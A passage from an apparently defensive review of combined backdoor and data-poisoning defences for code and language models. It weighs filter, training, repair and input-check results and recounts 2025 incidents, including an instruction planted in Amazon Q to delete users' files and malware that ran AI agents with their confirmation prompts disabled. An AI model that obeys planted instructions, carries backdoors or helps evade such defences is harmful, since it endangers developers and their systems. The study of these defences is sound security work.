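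False positives work the other way. If each defence wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs, and these errors are also independent, the share that at least one of them rejects is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143

or 14.3%. If the three always make the same errors, the share stays at 5%, and if their errors never overlap, it rises to 15%. The worst case is a set of defences that miss the same attacks but reject different clean inputs. The developer then loses three times as many clean inputs and stops no more attacks.

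A small group of attacks that all three defences miss can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that none of the defences can detect 10% of the attacks, and that they fail independently on the rest. To have the same overall miss rates as before, they must miss 11%, 22% and 33% of the remaining attacks. The combination then misses 10.7% of all attacks, more than four times the original estimate. For KillBadCode and EliBadCode, triggers that differ from sample to sample may form such a group. An attacker who knows the defences will choose attacks from that 10% rather than at random, and will succeed every time.

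### Why the product rule fails across stages

Multiplying miss rates makes sense for several input checks on the same model, because each check examines the same triggered inputs. It makes much less sense for defences at different stages. A data filter that misses 20% leaves a fifth of the poisoned samples in the training set, while an input check that misses 20% lets through a fifth of the triggered inputs. The filter's miss rate is a poor predictor of how often the attack will succeed, because a handful of poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

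Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, present a software library for measuring how a defence affects threats, including those it was not designed for. One of their experiments shows how far an attack's success can depart from what the number of poisoned samples would suggest. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a general language model with three billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They poisoned some of the 67,349 training records by inserting a meaningless trigger word and assigning the attacker's label, then repeated the training with differential privacy. The table shows the average attack success rate over five runs.

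| Poisoned records | No defence | Differential privacy, ε = 8 | Differential privacy, ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

A filter that removes 90% of the poison before training may have almost no effect on the attack if the attacker planted enough records. If the attacker planted 673, about 67 remain, and the attack still succeeds 99% of the time. If the attacker planted 67, six or seven remain, and the success rate drops to perhaps 20%.

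The same figures suggest that a combination can also do much better than multiplication predicts. With 673 poisoned records, the filter alone would leave a success rate of 99%, and differential privacy at ε = 8 leaves 55%. If the filter first reduces the poison to 67 records, differential privacy should bring the success rate down to about 4%, whereas multiplying the two rates gives 54%. Nobody has tested this combination, and the estimate assumes that the filter misses poisoned records at random and that losing some clean ones does no harm. It is still a better theoretical argument for cross-stage combinations than the product rule, because it describes how an early defence could weaken the attack enough for a later one to work.

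The argument doesn't apply to two defences that look for the same clue. Waheed and colleagues also ran ONION, which removes words that look out of place, on both the training data and the finished model's inputs. It removed the trigger from every triggered input, and the attack success rate stayed at 7% to 8% whether the attacker had poisoned 6 records or 3,367. The remaining successes were probably ordinary errors, since the model also misclassified 6% to 7% of clean inputs. But a trigger that ONION didn't flag as out of place would get through both in training and in use. ONION also wrongly flagged most clean samples when Sun and colleagues tried it on code, so it should not be expected to work as well on a code model.

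### Predicting which defences conflict

A developer who also wants to prevent leaks or prove ownership needs defences against different threats, and those defences can undermine one another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a procedure, Def\Con, for predicting when this will happen. It uses existing defences without modification and requires no experiment.

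Two defences are aligned, in the paper's terms, if neither affects the threat that the other addresses, if the first makes the second more effective, or if success at the first implies success at the second. They conflict in two situations. The later defence may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or it may override the changes that the earlier one made. To check a pair, the developer goes through four questions:

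1. Do the defences act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or all the training data? If so, it is likely to override the earlier one, and they conflict. If it changes only some samples or answers, or nothing, they are aligned.
3. Does the earlier defence make use of a vulnerability, as many watermarks do with backdoors? If not, they are aligned. If so, go to question 4.
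4. Does the later defence protect against that vulnerability, even as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they are aligned.

The paper compares this with a simpler rule from earlier research: defences are compatible if they act at different stages and incompatible otherwise. Every cross-stage combination counts as compatible under this rule, so the rule's accuracy matters for the 2024 proposal.

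On eight pairs that other researchers had already tested, the simple rule had a balanced accuracy of 40% and Def\Con 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a rule identifies correctly. A rule that calls everything compatible scores 50%. Duddu and colleagues then tested 30 new pairs on two sets of small images, one of clothing and one of faces. The simple rule scored 36% and Def\Con 81%, or 86% after they adjusted the defences' settings. The simple rule scored below 50% in both tests because it missed every conflict, all of which were between defences at different stages, and rejected some pairs at the same stage that worked well together.

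These figures measure how well each rule predicts compatibility on image classifiers, not how well the combinations stop attacks, and the team tested no code models. The 90% is weak evidence by itself because the team had used earlier studies to develop Def\Con. The 30 new pairs are a fairer test, although the team left out ten pairs in which both defences change the training process. Both rules predict that all ten pairs conflict. If those predictions are correct, including the pairs would raise the simple rule's accuracy to around 65% and Def\Con's to over 90%.

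Def\Con's successes also cover a narrow range of conflicts. Of the 30 new pairs, it correctly identified five as conflicting, and all five consist of a watermark followed by a defence that removes backdoors. None of the pairs in either test led to the "conflict" answer in question 2, so the experiments didn't test whether a defence that changes the whole model overrides an earlier one at the same stage.

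One conflict the procedure missed suggests that overriding also happens across stages, where the procedure doesn't check for it. The team trained image classifiers to resist adversarial examples and then pruned them, removing parameters that seemed to support a backdoor. After pruning, the clothing classifier's accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 77% to 46%, and the face classifier's fell from 37% to zero. No change of settings solved the problem. The researchers suspect that some parameters store both the backdoor and what the model learned from adversarial training. A developer who repairs a backdoor in an adversarially trained code model should therefore measure its robustness again after the repair.

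Def\Con checks combinations of three or more defences in pairs. The paper gives a few examples of three defences working together, all built from pairs that had already passed. Two of these combinations have identical results for clothing images, down to the last decimal, which is probably a copying error. A few successes chosen this way can't show how often three defences fail together even though each pair works.

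Two other limits matter for the 2024 proposal. The team excluded pairs of defences with the same aim, such as two ways of removing a backdoor. Def\Con therefore addresses whether defences against different threats can coexist, but doesn't show whether several backdoor defences together beat the best one alone. The team also excluded filters that clean the training data, the kind of before-training defence that researchers have studied most in code models, because earlier research had found them not robust.

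### A watermark followed by backdoor removal

No experiment has tested Def\Con on a code model, but its questions are easy to apply to one. Suppose the owner of a code collection watermarks it, a developer trains a model on it, and the developer then removes backdoors from the model. The two defences act at different stages, so question 3 applies. *CodeMark* (2023) calls its marks "watermarking backdoors", so the answer to question 3 is yes. Backdoor removal protects against this vulnerability, so the answer to question 4 is also yes, and Def\Con predicts a conflict.

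The prediction was right in the image experiments, but the details are less clear-cut. When Duddu and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of a watermarked clothing classifier on clean images, the owner's test no longer detected the watermark in any run. For faces, the average detection rate after fine-tuning was 80%, which fits four successes and one failure in five runs. Pruning the clothing classifier also left an average detection rate of 80%. With a smaller trigger and more watermarked images, the owner could detect the watermark every time, but the attack success rate after pruning was still 60%, so the defence hardly worked. The team still counted the conflict as resolved for that data set because pruning did no better without the watermark.

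In each test of model watermarks, the attack success rate and the watermark's accuracy were identical or nearly so, which suggests that the same white patch in the image served as both backdoor and watermark. If so, removing one would also remove the other. In practice, an attacker's trigger would differ from the owner's watermark, and a precise repair might remove only the trigger.

For code models, the outcome probably depends on how precise the repair is. EliBadCode searches only for names, so it is unlikely to find and unlearn a CodeMark trigger such as `range(0, n)`. It also doesn't handle code completion, the task CodeMark was designed for. General fine-tuning or pruning might damage the watermark more because it doesn't target a particular trigger. Using DeCoMa, the filter from Xiao and colleagues, would create the same conflict before training.

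Def\Con's only error on the eight known pairs was to predict that differential privacy would suppress a dataset watermark, as it does backdoors. The watermark survived, apparently because its small changes kept the images similar to the rest of the data. CodeMark's rewrites are likewise meant to look like ordinary code, so they might survive some defences for the same reason. *CodeMark* claims robustness based on its own tests, but nobody has tested this combination.

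The conflict also hurts mainly the owner of the data, who loses the evidence, while the developer who removed the backdoors may not notice or care. A developer who wants to watermark their own model can avoid the problem by repairing it first and then marking its answers. Under Question 2, this combination is compatible because the watermark changes only some of the answers. In the image experiments, a watermark that altered 0.2% of a model's answers counted as compatible with pruning. The attack success rate on faces was 40% with both defences and 9% with pruning alone. Marking a few answers can't change how the pruned model reacts to a trigger, so the gap mainly shows how much the results of pruning vary from run to run.

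### When a defence affects another threat

Even when used alone, a defence can also make an unrelated attack easier. In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) reviewed such side effects, mostly in classifiers. They suspect that most of these effects come from memorisation and from overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data.

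They predict a defence's side effects by looking for a factor that the defence changes and an attack exploits. For instance, adversarial training makes a model's behaviour on its training data differ more from its behaviour on other data. Membership inference exploits this difference, so adversarial training should make it easier. Differential privacy reduces the difference and should make membership inference harder. Experiments agree with both predictions. Sometimes a defence changes several factors that have opposite effects on the attack, and the researcher has to judge which matters most.

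Adversarial training has the most worrying side effects in the review. It makes membership inference and the reconstruction of training data easier and, in at least one study, also makes the model easier to copy. If this also holds for code models, a developer who trains a vulnerability detector to ignore harmless renaming could make it leak more about the private code in its training set. The effect on membership inference shrinks with more training data and grows with model size.

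Adversarial training seems to counter some kinds of poisoning but not others. Duddu and colleagues cite experiments in which it suppressed watermarks made from backdoors, which suggests that it can suppress an attacker's backdoor too. However, the 2023 review describes poison designed to make adversarially trained models less accurate. Unlike a backdoor, this poison has no trigger to suppress. It manipulates features that a robust model still relies on. In code, adversarial training that renames variables might disrupt a trigger hidden in a name but would probably leave one made of dead code intact. This is an inference from how the training works, not a result from any of these studies.

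Amulet adds little support for the claim that adversarial training harms privacy. Waheed and colleagues tested attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a person's hidden characteristic, such as race or sex. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which the team considers negligible. On face images, accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at one setting, but the results varied widely and accuracy for sex fell slightly. The adversarial training had also largely failed there, since the model classified only a third of adversarial examples correctly. The team didn't test how adversarial training affects membership inference or reconstruction, which are closer to the risk of leaking code.

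The team concludes that adversarial training may make models easier to copy. They measured this by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original. Fidelity often increased with the strength of the adversarial training. That comparison doesn't include an undefended model, but a separate experiment in the paper does. The table lists that experiment's figures beside the results for the weakest and strongest adversarial training.

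| Data set | No defence | Weakest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census records | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Clothing images | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Face images | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

Weak adversarial training therefore seems to make copying slightly harder, if the two experiments are comparable. Strong adversarial training made it clearly easier only for clothing and faces. The 99.7% for faces is less alarming than it looks, because the original model's accuracy had fallen to 66%. It may have been giving nearly the same answer to every image, which would make it easy to copy but of little use.

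Differential privacy has a more useful side effect, as the backdoor experiment on Llama shows, but only against small amounts of poison. Waheed and colleagues connect this to a mathematical limit on how much a few records can achieve. To reduce the "attack cost", a measure of how far the model is from what the attacker wants, by a factor of τ, the attacker must alter at least

n ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

records. This guarantee is weaker than the experiment might suggest. At ε = 1, an attacker who wants a hundredfold reduction may need only five records, and at ε = 8 the limit is below one record. It can't explain why the defence held against 67. The clipping and noise probably did more than the guarantee promises, and an attacker might find poison against which they do less. The 2023 review also reports that the benefit in earlier studies depended on the training settings.

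In that experiment, differential privacy reduced accuracy on clean data by at most 2 points at ε = 8, but by up to 7.6 at ε = 1. According to the review, it can also make adversarial examples easier to find, although one study found the opposite with other settings. A developer might add adversarial training to compensate, but both defences change the training process, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. Earlier researchers who simply combined the two did find that the models performed worse on new data. Others got better results by designing a joint training method, which takes more work than combining two existing defences.

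Data filters can have side effects too. The review describes experiments in which researchers removed the samples a model had memorised most strongly and retrained it. The new model memorised other samples instead, and these became easier to identify by membership inference. A filter that discards unusual code might likewise expose the next most unusual files, perhaps including one with a password. Def\Con would not predict this, because a filter doesn't use a vulnerability.

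A filter can also weaken the formal guarantee of differential privacy. KillBadCode uses the whole data set to select suspicious tokens, so adding a single file could change which tokens it selects and cause it to remove hundreds of other files. The privacy calculation would then cover the filtered data but not the original collection. This problem follows from the definition of differential privacy and would not show up in tests of accuracy or attack success.

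Waheed and colleagues did test whether removing data affects model copying, and found almost no effect. But accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% to 75% when they removed 10% of the training data, whereas the filters for code did little harm when they removed similar amounts. The difference may be due to which samples were removed, which the paper describes as the least influential in one place and the most influential in another. Amulet can't yet apply several defences to one model, so it can reveal side effects that a developer should look for but can't measure how two defences interact.

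## Experiments that combine defences across stages

The largest comparison on code models tested its five defences separately. More direct evidence on combinations comes from a contest between university teams and from experiments on image and text classifiers. In most of these, the combined defence had advantages that its parts lacked when tested alone.

### What a fair comparison requires

A combination usually gets more computation than its best single defence and makes more false positives. If the experimenter lowered the threshold of the best input check until it rejected as many clean inputs as the whole combination, that check alone would stop more attacks than before. A fair measure is therefore

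gain = ASR with the best single defence − ASR with the combination, at equal cost

The drawbacks of defences at different stages are hard to compare directly. A data filter's false positives remove clean training samples, which did little harm in the KillBadCode experiments, while an input check's false positives can leave users without an answer. An experimenter can compare the two by measuring how many ordinary inputs the finished system answers correctly. Computation needs to be measured separately, because a filter runs once but an input check runs on every request.

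The experimenter also needs results for smaller combinations, to find out whether any defence is redundant. Three defences give eight configurations, including the one with no defence. A test of KillBadCode, DeCE and CodePurify would be practical, because all three have been run on CodeBERT for defect detection. CodePurify is applied after training, so the eight configurations need only four trained models for each attack. Five repetitions would take 20 training runs per attack, which is feasible for a model as small as CodeBERT.

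Finally, experiments should test an attacker who knows about all the combined defences and can attack at more than one stage. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes AdvTrojan, a 2021 attack that works only when a tampered model receives a specially altered input. It can get past defences that treat backdoors and adversarial examples as separate threats. The survey recommends layered defences, partly because a data filter cannot detect tampering with a model's weights. This is a good reason to defend several stages, but it doesn't establish how well any particular set of layers works.

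### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

A contest can supply the adaptive attackers that most papers lack. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes one that Amazon organised for ten university teams. Five teams built secure coding assistants, and the other five built programs that attacked those assistants through multi-turn conversations. Amazon built an 8-billion-parameter code model for the defenders to start from. The contest had three tournaments, so both sides could learn from earlier rounds.

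Four defending teams reached the final, according to Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder Advances to the Finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*: its own AlquistCoder, PurpCorn-PLAN from Illinois, Lioncoders from Columbia and Purpl3pwn3rs from Carnegie Mellon. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) reported that PurpCorn-PLAN won with an assistant built on Amazon's model. AlquistCoder came second.

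This ranking compares whole systems, so it can't show whether a team did well because of its training, its run-time checks or both. Suppose one team trained its model to write secure code and also screened requests and answers. It might win because of the training alone, or lose because the screening blocked too many harmless requests. In its published rules, Amazon asked defenders to keep their models useful, so excessive caution should have counted against them.

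The contest also added human judges for the finals to make up for weaknesses in the automatic evaluation, the runner-up explained in Czech Technical University's *CTU's Team AlquistCoder Places Second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge Finals*. The detailed scores were not yet public, and the team could only guess why the winner had done better.

*PurpCode* (2025) reports results from one of the defending teams, probably PurpCorn-PLAN, judging by the name. The 32-billion-parameter version of PurpCode scored 94.8% on CodeLMSec, a test of how often a model writes secure code, while five other models scored between 57.8% and 78.1%. The paper also reports that Qwen3 models wrote more secure code than o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both leading models at the time, when a system prompt told them to emphasise safety. Some of the security that a team attributes to training may therefore come from a simple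 instruction, so an experimenter would have to test the two separately.

The team also built a test from 1,000 conversations in which attackers had targeted the 8-billion-parameter version of PurpCode in the final tournament. These are more realistic than invented prompts, but replaying them against another model loses much of the attackers' adaptation, because their later messages responded to PurpCode's answers and another model might have answered differently. The team used CodeGuru, an automatic code scanner, to check whether the resulting programs were secure, so a program would count as secure if CodeGuru could not recognise its vulnerabilities.

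The attackers in this contest could only talk to the models, not poison the training data or tamper with the weights, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. The organisers could measure the value of run-time checks against the threats the contest did cover by entering each system twice, once with the checks switched off, and letting the attackers adapt to both versions. The rules for the next contest, which Amazon planned to conclude in October 2026, extend the task to assistants that build complete web applications. These assistants offer more places for run-time checks, so comparing versions with and without the checks would be more useful.

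### Filtering data before repairing the model

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, come closer to a controlled test of a cross-stage combination. They started from an observation about adversarial examples in image classifiers. A clean model with ten classes assigns these altered images to all the wrong classes about equally often, but one backdoored model assigned over 40% of them to the attacker's target class. The altered images seem to activate the same neurons as the trigger.

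The team had already used this in a repair method called Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE). The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which also weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. The defender then finds images on which the original and repaired models disagree, removes them as probably poisoned, and repeats the repair with the cleaner data.

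The newer method, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), adds a second data filter called SPECTRE, which looks for statistical outliers. It also averages successive versions of the repaired model and applies unlearning to the images identified as poisoned. In the cross-stage version, the defender first filters the whole training set with SPECTRE, trains a model on what remains, and repairs that model. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

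| Attack | No defence | SPECTRE, then training | PBE | PUD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets (small patch) | 99.0% | 93.1% | 11.3% | 1.1% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 93.5% | 39.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 96.0% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% | 1.0% |

PUD had the lowest attack success rate in every row, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.8% and 94.3%, compared with about 94% to 95% without a defence. Its attack success rate was about ten percentage points lower than PBE's for BadNets, but only 0.3 points lower for Blend. Most of the protection therefore came from the repair, although PBE also filters data and needs access to the training set, so it isn't a pure after-training baseline.

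The results for SPECTRE illustrate how little a good filter can achieve by itself. It removed 4,259 of 5,000 images poisoned with BadNets, or 85%. The paper gives the number of poisoned images as both 500 and 5,000. If the attack success rates come from the larger set, the 741 remaining images were enough for an almost perfect backdoor, and so were the 151 that remained with SIG.

The filter counts also allow a rough check of whether two defences miss the same samples. For BadNets, SPECTRE missed 741 of the 5,000 poisoned images and PBE's comparison of predictions missed 59. If their errors were independent, both would miss

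5,000 × (741 / 5,000) × (59 / 5,000) ≈ 9 images

PUD, which uses both filters, missed eight images. For AdvDoor, an attack designed to evade detection, the same calculation predicts 27 missed images, but PUD missed 12. The two filters seem to complement each other, probably because one examines the structure of the data and the other compares two models. But PUD also improves the repaired model between rounds of filtering, which may explain part of the result. The counts also don't show how many clean images each filter discarded, which matters because a filter can always catch more poisoned images by discarding more images overall.

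Niu and colleagues tested PUD's additions one at a time, but only against Blend and only on an already trained model. In this test, SPECTRE cleaned the small data set used for the repair, not the original training data, so all the steps took place after training.

| Version | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
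| PBE | 1.15% | 90.9% | 50.6% | 346 |
| PBE with model averaging | 0.84% | 90.4% | 56.7% | 419 |
| PBE with SPECTRE | 1.02% | 92.4% | 61.1% | 457 |
| PBE with unlearning | 0.48% | 90.6% | 50.7% | 401 |
| PUD (all three) | 0.55% | 92.0% | 59.4% | 664 |

The full combination was not the best on any of the three measures. Adding only unlearning gave a slightly lower attack success rate, and adding only SPECTRE gave better accuracy on both clean images and adversarial examples. PUD did nearly as well on all three, but its overhead was almost twice that of PBE (the paper gives no unit). A developer who cares only about this backdoor would do as well with unlearning alone. One who also cares about adversarial examples might prefer PUD, or PBE with SPECTRE, which has less overhead and leaves a backdoor success rate of only 1%.

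The difference of 0.07 points between PUD and PBE with unlearning is also too small to mean much, since it amounts to about seven images in a test set of 10,000. When one defence has already cut the attack success rate to 1%, combining it with others can barely lower the rate further. An adaptive attack would be a better test of the extra parts, but the five main attacks in the study all predate PUD.

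### A training defence with a check on inputs

*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023) counters the attacker's backdoor by planting a second one. The method, Non-adversarial Backdoor (NAB), uses an existing filter to select suspicious training images, usually 5% of the data. A separate model then guesses the correct labels of these images. Where a guess differs from the given label, the defender replaces the label with the guess and adds a "stamp" to the image, a patch of two by two pixels in one corner. A model trained on this data learns that the stamp overrides the attacker's trigger, so the defender stamps every input once the model is in use.

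NAB can also check inputs. If f(x) is the model's answer to an image x, and S(x) is the same image with the stamp, the defender rejects the image when

f(x) ≠ f(S(x))

A clean image should get the same answer with or without the stamp. If the image contains the attacker's trigger, it should get the attacker's answer without the stamp and a different answer with it.

The experiments covered five attacks on CIFAR-10. Without the input check, NAB cut the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. However, the model classified only 73% of triggered images correctly, because it often chose a wrong class other than the attacker's. With the check, the system either rejected or correctly classified 99.4% of triggered images.

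The improvement from 73% to 99.4% is partly because rejecting a triggered image now counts as a success. The system rejected 94.4% of triggered images. A system that rejected everything would score 100%, so the rejection rate for clean images also matters, and it was only 3.4%. Most of those clean images would have received wrong answers anyway, so the share of clean images accepted and answered correctly fell only from 92.4% to 91.7%. This is a good trade for a security check, though the check requires running the model twice on every input.

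The comparison with other defences is less fair. Anti-Backdoor Learning classified 87% of triggered images correctly, more than NAB without its check, but Liu and colleagues did not test it with an input check. They also could not test NAB's check on an ordinary model, because it works only if the model has learned to react to the stamp. A suitable baseline would be another input check, applied to an undefended model and allowed to reject the same 3.4% of clean images.

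NAB can work when its first step selects many clean samples, but it can fail when that step misses most of the poisoned ones. When attackers had poisoned 1% of the data with BadNets and the filter selected 5%, at least four in five selected images were clean, yet the attack success rate still fell to 0.8% and accuracy barely changed. This is encouraging for code, where filters often flag far more clean samples than poisoned ones. But when attackers had poisoned 10% and the filter selected only 1%, the attack still succeeded 62% of the time. Defenders don't know the poisoning rate, so they could easily select too few samples.

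To use NAB on code, a developer could choose an unusual but harmless comment as the stamp. Guessing the correct labels would be harder, because models for defect detection were right only about 60% of the time in the CodePurify experiments. A label guesser that accurate would assign wrong labels to many clean functions. The attacker's backdoor also remains in the model, so anyone who runs the downloaded weights without the stamp is exposed to it. Later backdoor removal might also disable the stamp, the kind of conflict Def\Con predicts for watermarks.

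### Several steps after training

Some methods described as unified defences combine several steps at one stage. Every step in *Expose Before You Defend* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) acts on a finished model, so the results aren't evidence for combining defences across stages. The study is still informative because it tests the same repair methods with and without an earlier step, using the same 500 clean images.

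In the earlier step, clean unlearning, the defender makes the model forget its normal task by training it to make errors on the clean images until its accuracy is close to random guessing. The backdoor mostly survives, because the attacker designed it to work independently of the normal task. The model then tends to give the attacker's target label for any input, which reveals the label to the defender. In the team's own repair method, Recover-Pruning, the defender restores the normal task and removes the neurons that change most during the restoration. The table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

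| Repair method | Used alone: ASR, accuracy | After clean unlearning: ASR, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3%, 92.2% | 6.9%, 89.7% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 9.6%, 91.9% | 2.7%, 90.9% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 37.6%, 86.0% | 10.7%, 90.8% |
| Recover-Pruning | 7.5%, 91.0% | 1.4%, 91.4% |

Clean unlearning made all four methods more effective. The best combination reduced the attack success rate to 1.4%, about six percentage points lower than the best method used alone, with no loss of accuracy. However, clean unlearning followed by fine-tuning was only slightly more effective than Recover-Pruning alone, and the resulting model was less accurate.

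After clean unlearning, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the average success rate of nine of the ten attacks to 1.4%, but the tenth, which uses adversarial noise, still succeeded 95% of the time. An attacker who knew about this combination would choose the tenth attack, so its result matters more than the 10.7% average across all ten. A study of combined defences should therefore report the highest attack success rate as well as the mean.

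The results on text were much weaker. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify film reviews, tweets and news, and tested six attacks on each of four data sets.

| Data set | ONION | Fine-tuning | Clean unlearning and Recover-Pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 41.4% | 43.1% | 24.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 40.1% | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Twitter | 64.4% | 33.8% | 17.0% |
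| AG's News | 45.5% | 22.9% | 18.7% |

The figures are average attack success rates. Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary errors, since the repaired models also misclassified 6% to 11% of clean texts. The combination beat fine-tuning by only about one percentage point on IMDB. The text results don't include Recover-Pruning on its own, so they don't show how much clean unlearning contributed.

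### From image classifiers to code models

Code, like text, consists of tokens, so the gap between images and text is a reason for caution about code. PUD needs adversarial examples that resemble the attacker's trigger, but in code the two can be quite different. In the EliBadCode test, for example, an adversarial name worked only at a few positions in a function. PUD's underlying observation also can't be checked in a defect detector with two labels, because any adversarial version of a defective function that fools the detector must get the label "safe", whether or not there is a backdoor.

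These defences are also harder to apply to code generators than to classifiers. Clean unlearning can reveal a classifier's target label because there are only a few labels to choose from. After unlearning its normal task, a code generator might produce the attacker's insecure line or nonsense, and the defender would not know which part of the output to examine. NAB's input check tests whether two answers are equal, but a generator can write the same correct program in many ways. A developer would need to test whether the two programs differ in a way that affects security.

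The table compares the conditions of the studies.

| Study | Stages | Single defences tested | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Niu and colleagues | Before and after training | SPECTRE alone; PBE, which already includes a filter | Published earlier |
| Liu and colleagues | Before training and in use | NAB without its input check, but not the check alone | Published earlier |
| Li and colleagues | After training only | Four repair methods on images; no Recover-Pruning alone on text | Published earlier |
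| *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* | Depends on the team | A ranking of whole systems | Developed during the contest |

Experiments on language models have the same gaps. For example, Waheed and colleagues' ONION result for Llama comes from cleaning the training data and the inputs together, so it doesn't show whether cleaning only one would have been enough.

The amount of poison may matter even more than the type of model. The image experiments mostly used poisoning rates of 8% to 10%, and the lowest rate Liu and colleagues tested was 1%. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a small code model with a rate below 0.1%, and spectral signatures found none of the poison. SPECTRE might do better, but if it also found nothing, NAB would have no poisoned samples to stamp, PUD would start from a model whose backdoor was intact, and the repair step would have to remove the backdoor on its own.

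## Evidence from practice and the design of a lifecycle-wide defence

If a backdoor gets past the data filter, the training method and the repair, the programmer who reads the code the model generates may still notice the flaw.

### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested how often programmers notice poisoned suggestions. The study started with an online survey of 238 people, 214 of them students and only 24 working developers. About half said they often or always trusted tools that complete code as they type, compared with 12% for tools that generate code from a description. Those who distrusted the tools mostly complained about bugs and unsuitable answers, and only three people mentioned security. In a follow-up by email, 92% of those who replied were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

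The team then recruited 30 professional programmers from three companies, 12 of them security specialists, and split them into groups of ten. One group had a completion tool, one had a generation tool, and one had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen model that the team had poisoned, which the programmers didn't know. The programmers had to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up the internet address of a domain. For each task, the poisoned model suggested code with well-known security flaws.

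The table shows how many programmers in each group wrote code with a given flaw. The figures in brackets are the number who took the flawed code from the tool's suggestion.

| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Database query that an attacker can alter | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
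| System command that an attacker can extend | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

With the generation tool, 33 of the 34 flaws came directly from the model. With the completion tool, 13 of 24 did, mainly because most of those programmers looked for example code on the web first and ignored or never triggered the suggestions. In the database task, nearly everyone without a tool made the same mistake, so poisoning the model could hardly make things worse.

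The team credits three programmers with a secure system command, but one of them filtered out only two special characters. An attacker could still use other characters to add a command, so probably eight of the ten programmers using the generation tool wrote an insecure one.

Expertise didn't help much. None of the eight security specialists who had a tool used a secure encryption key. Most knew about the general risks when the team asked afterwards, but said they had concentrated on getting the code to work in the time available. The programmers without a tool mostly avoided the flaw in the system command because they left an option at its default setting, which happens to be safe.

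The study has no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of relying on a tool. Oh and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for risky scenarios were vulnerable, without any known attack. The groups were also small, and the tasks were unrelated to the participants' jobs.

More importantly, the programmers were accepting suggestions for their own code, not reviewing a colleague's work, which is what companies usually mean by code review. A second person with a security checklist might do better. But a coding agent can now submit hundreds of changed lines at once, which leaves a reviewer less time for each line than these programmers had. It would be unwise for a firm to count on its reviewers to catch what the automated defences miss unless it has measured how often they do.

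### Incidents from 2025

Three attacks from 2025 reached developers through routes other than the training data. In February, the security company ReversingLabs reported that the files of two models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran malicious code when loaded. This was an attack at the release stage. The site's scanner missed the files, which the attacker had compressed in an unusual way, and Hugging Face removed them after the report. The attack did not depend on the models' behaviour, so no backdoor test would have found it. A file format that stores only numbers and no code would have prevented it.

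In July, an attacker slipped an instruction into the public source code of Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. The instruction told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon's checks before release missed it, and the company shipped it in an official update. Amazon blamed an access token with excessive permissions in its build system and said that the attacker's syntax error had kept the instruction from running.

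In August, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. The malware searched programmers' computers for passwords and keys. It also tried to use AI agents already installed there for the search, starting them with their confirmation prompts switched off. This attack came at the use stage, and the prompts failed as a safeguard because an intruder could disable them.

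Such reports can't give attack rates because they don't record how many models, updates or packages were harmless, or how many attacks nobody noticed. They also overrepresent attacks with visible effects. People notice a deleted disk, but an insecure line from a poisoned model looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and the team that fixes it has little reason to suspect the model. The absence of data poisoning from these three cases is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

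### What official guidance asks for

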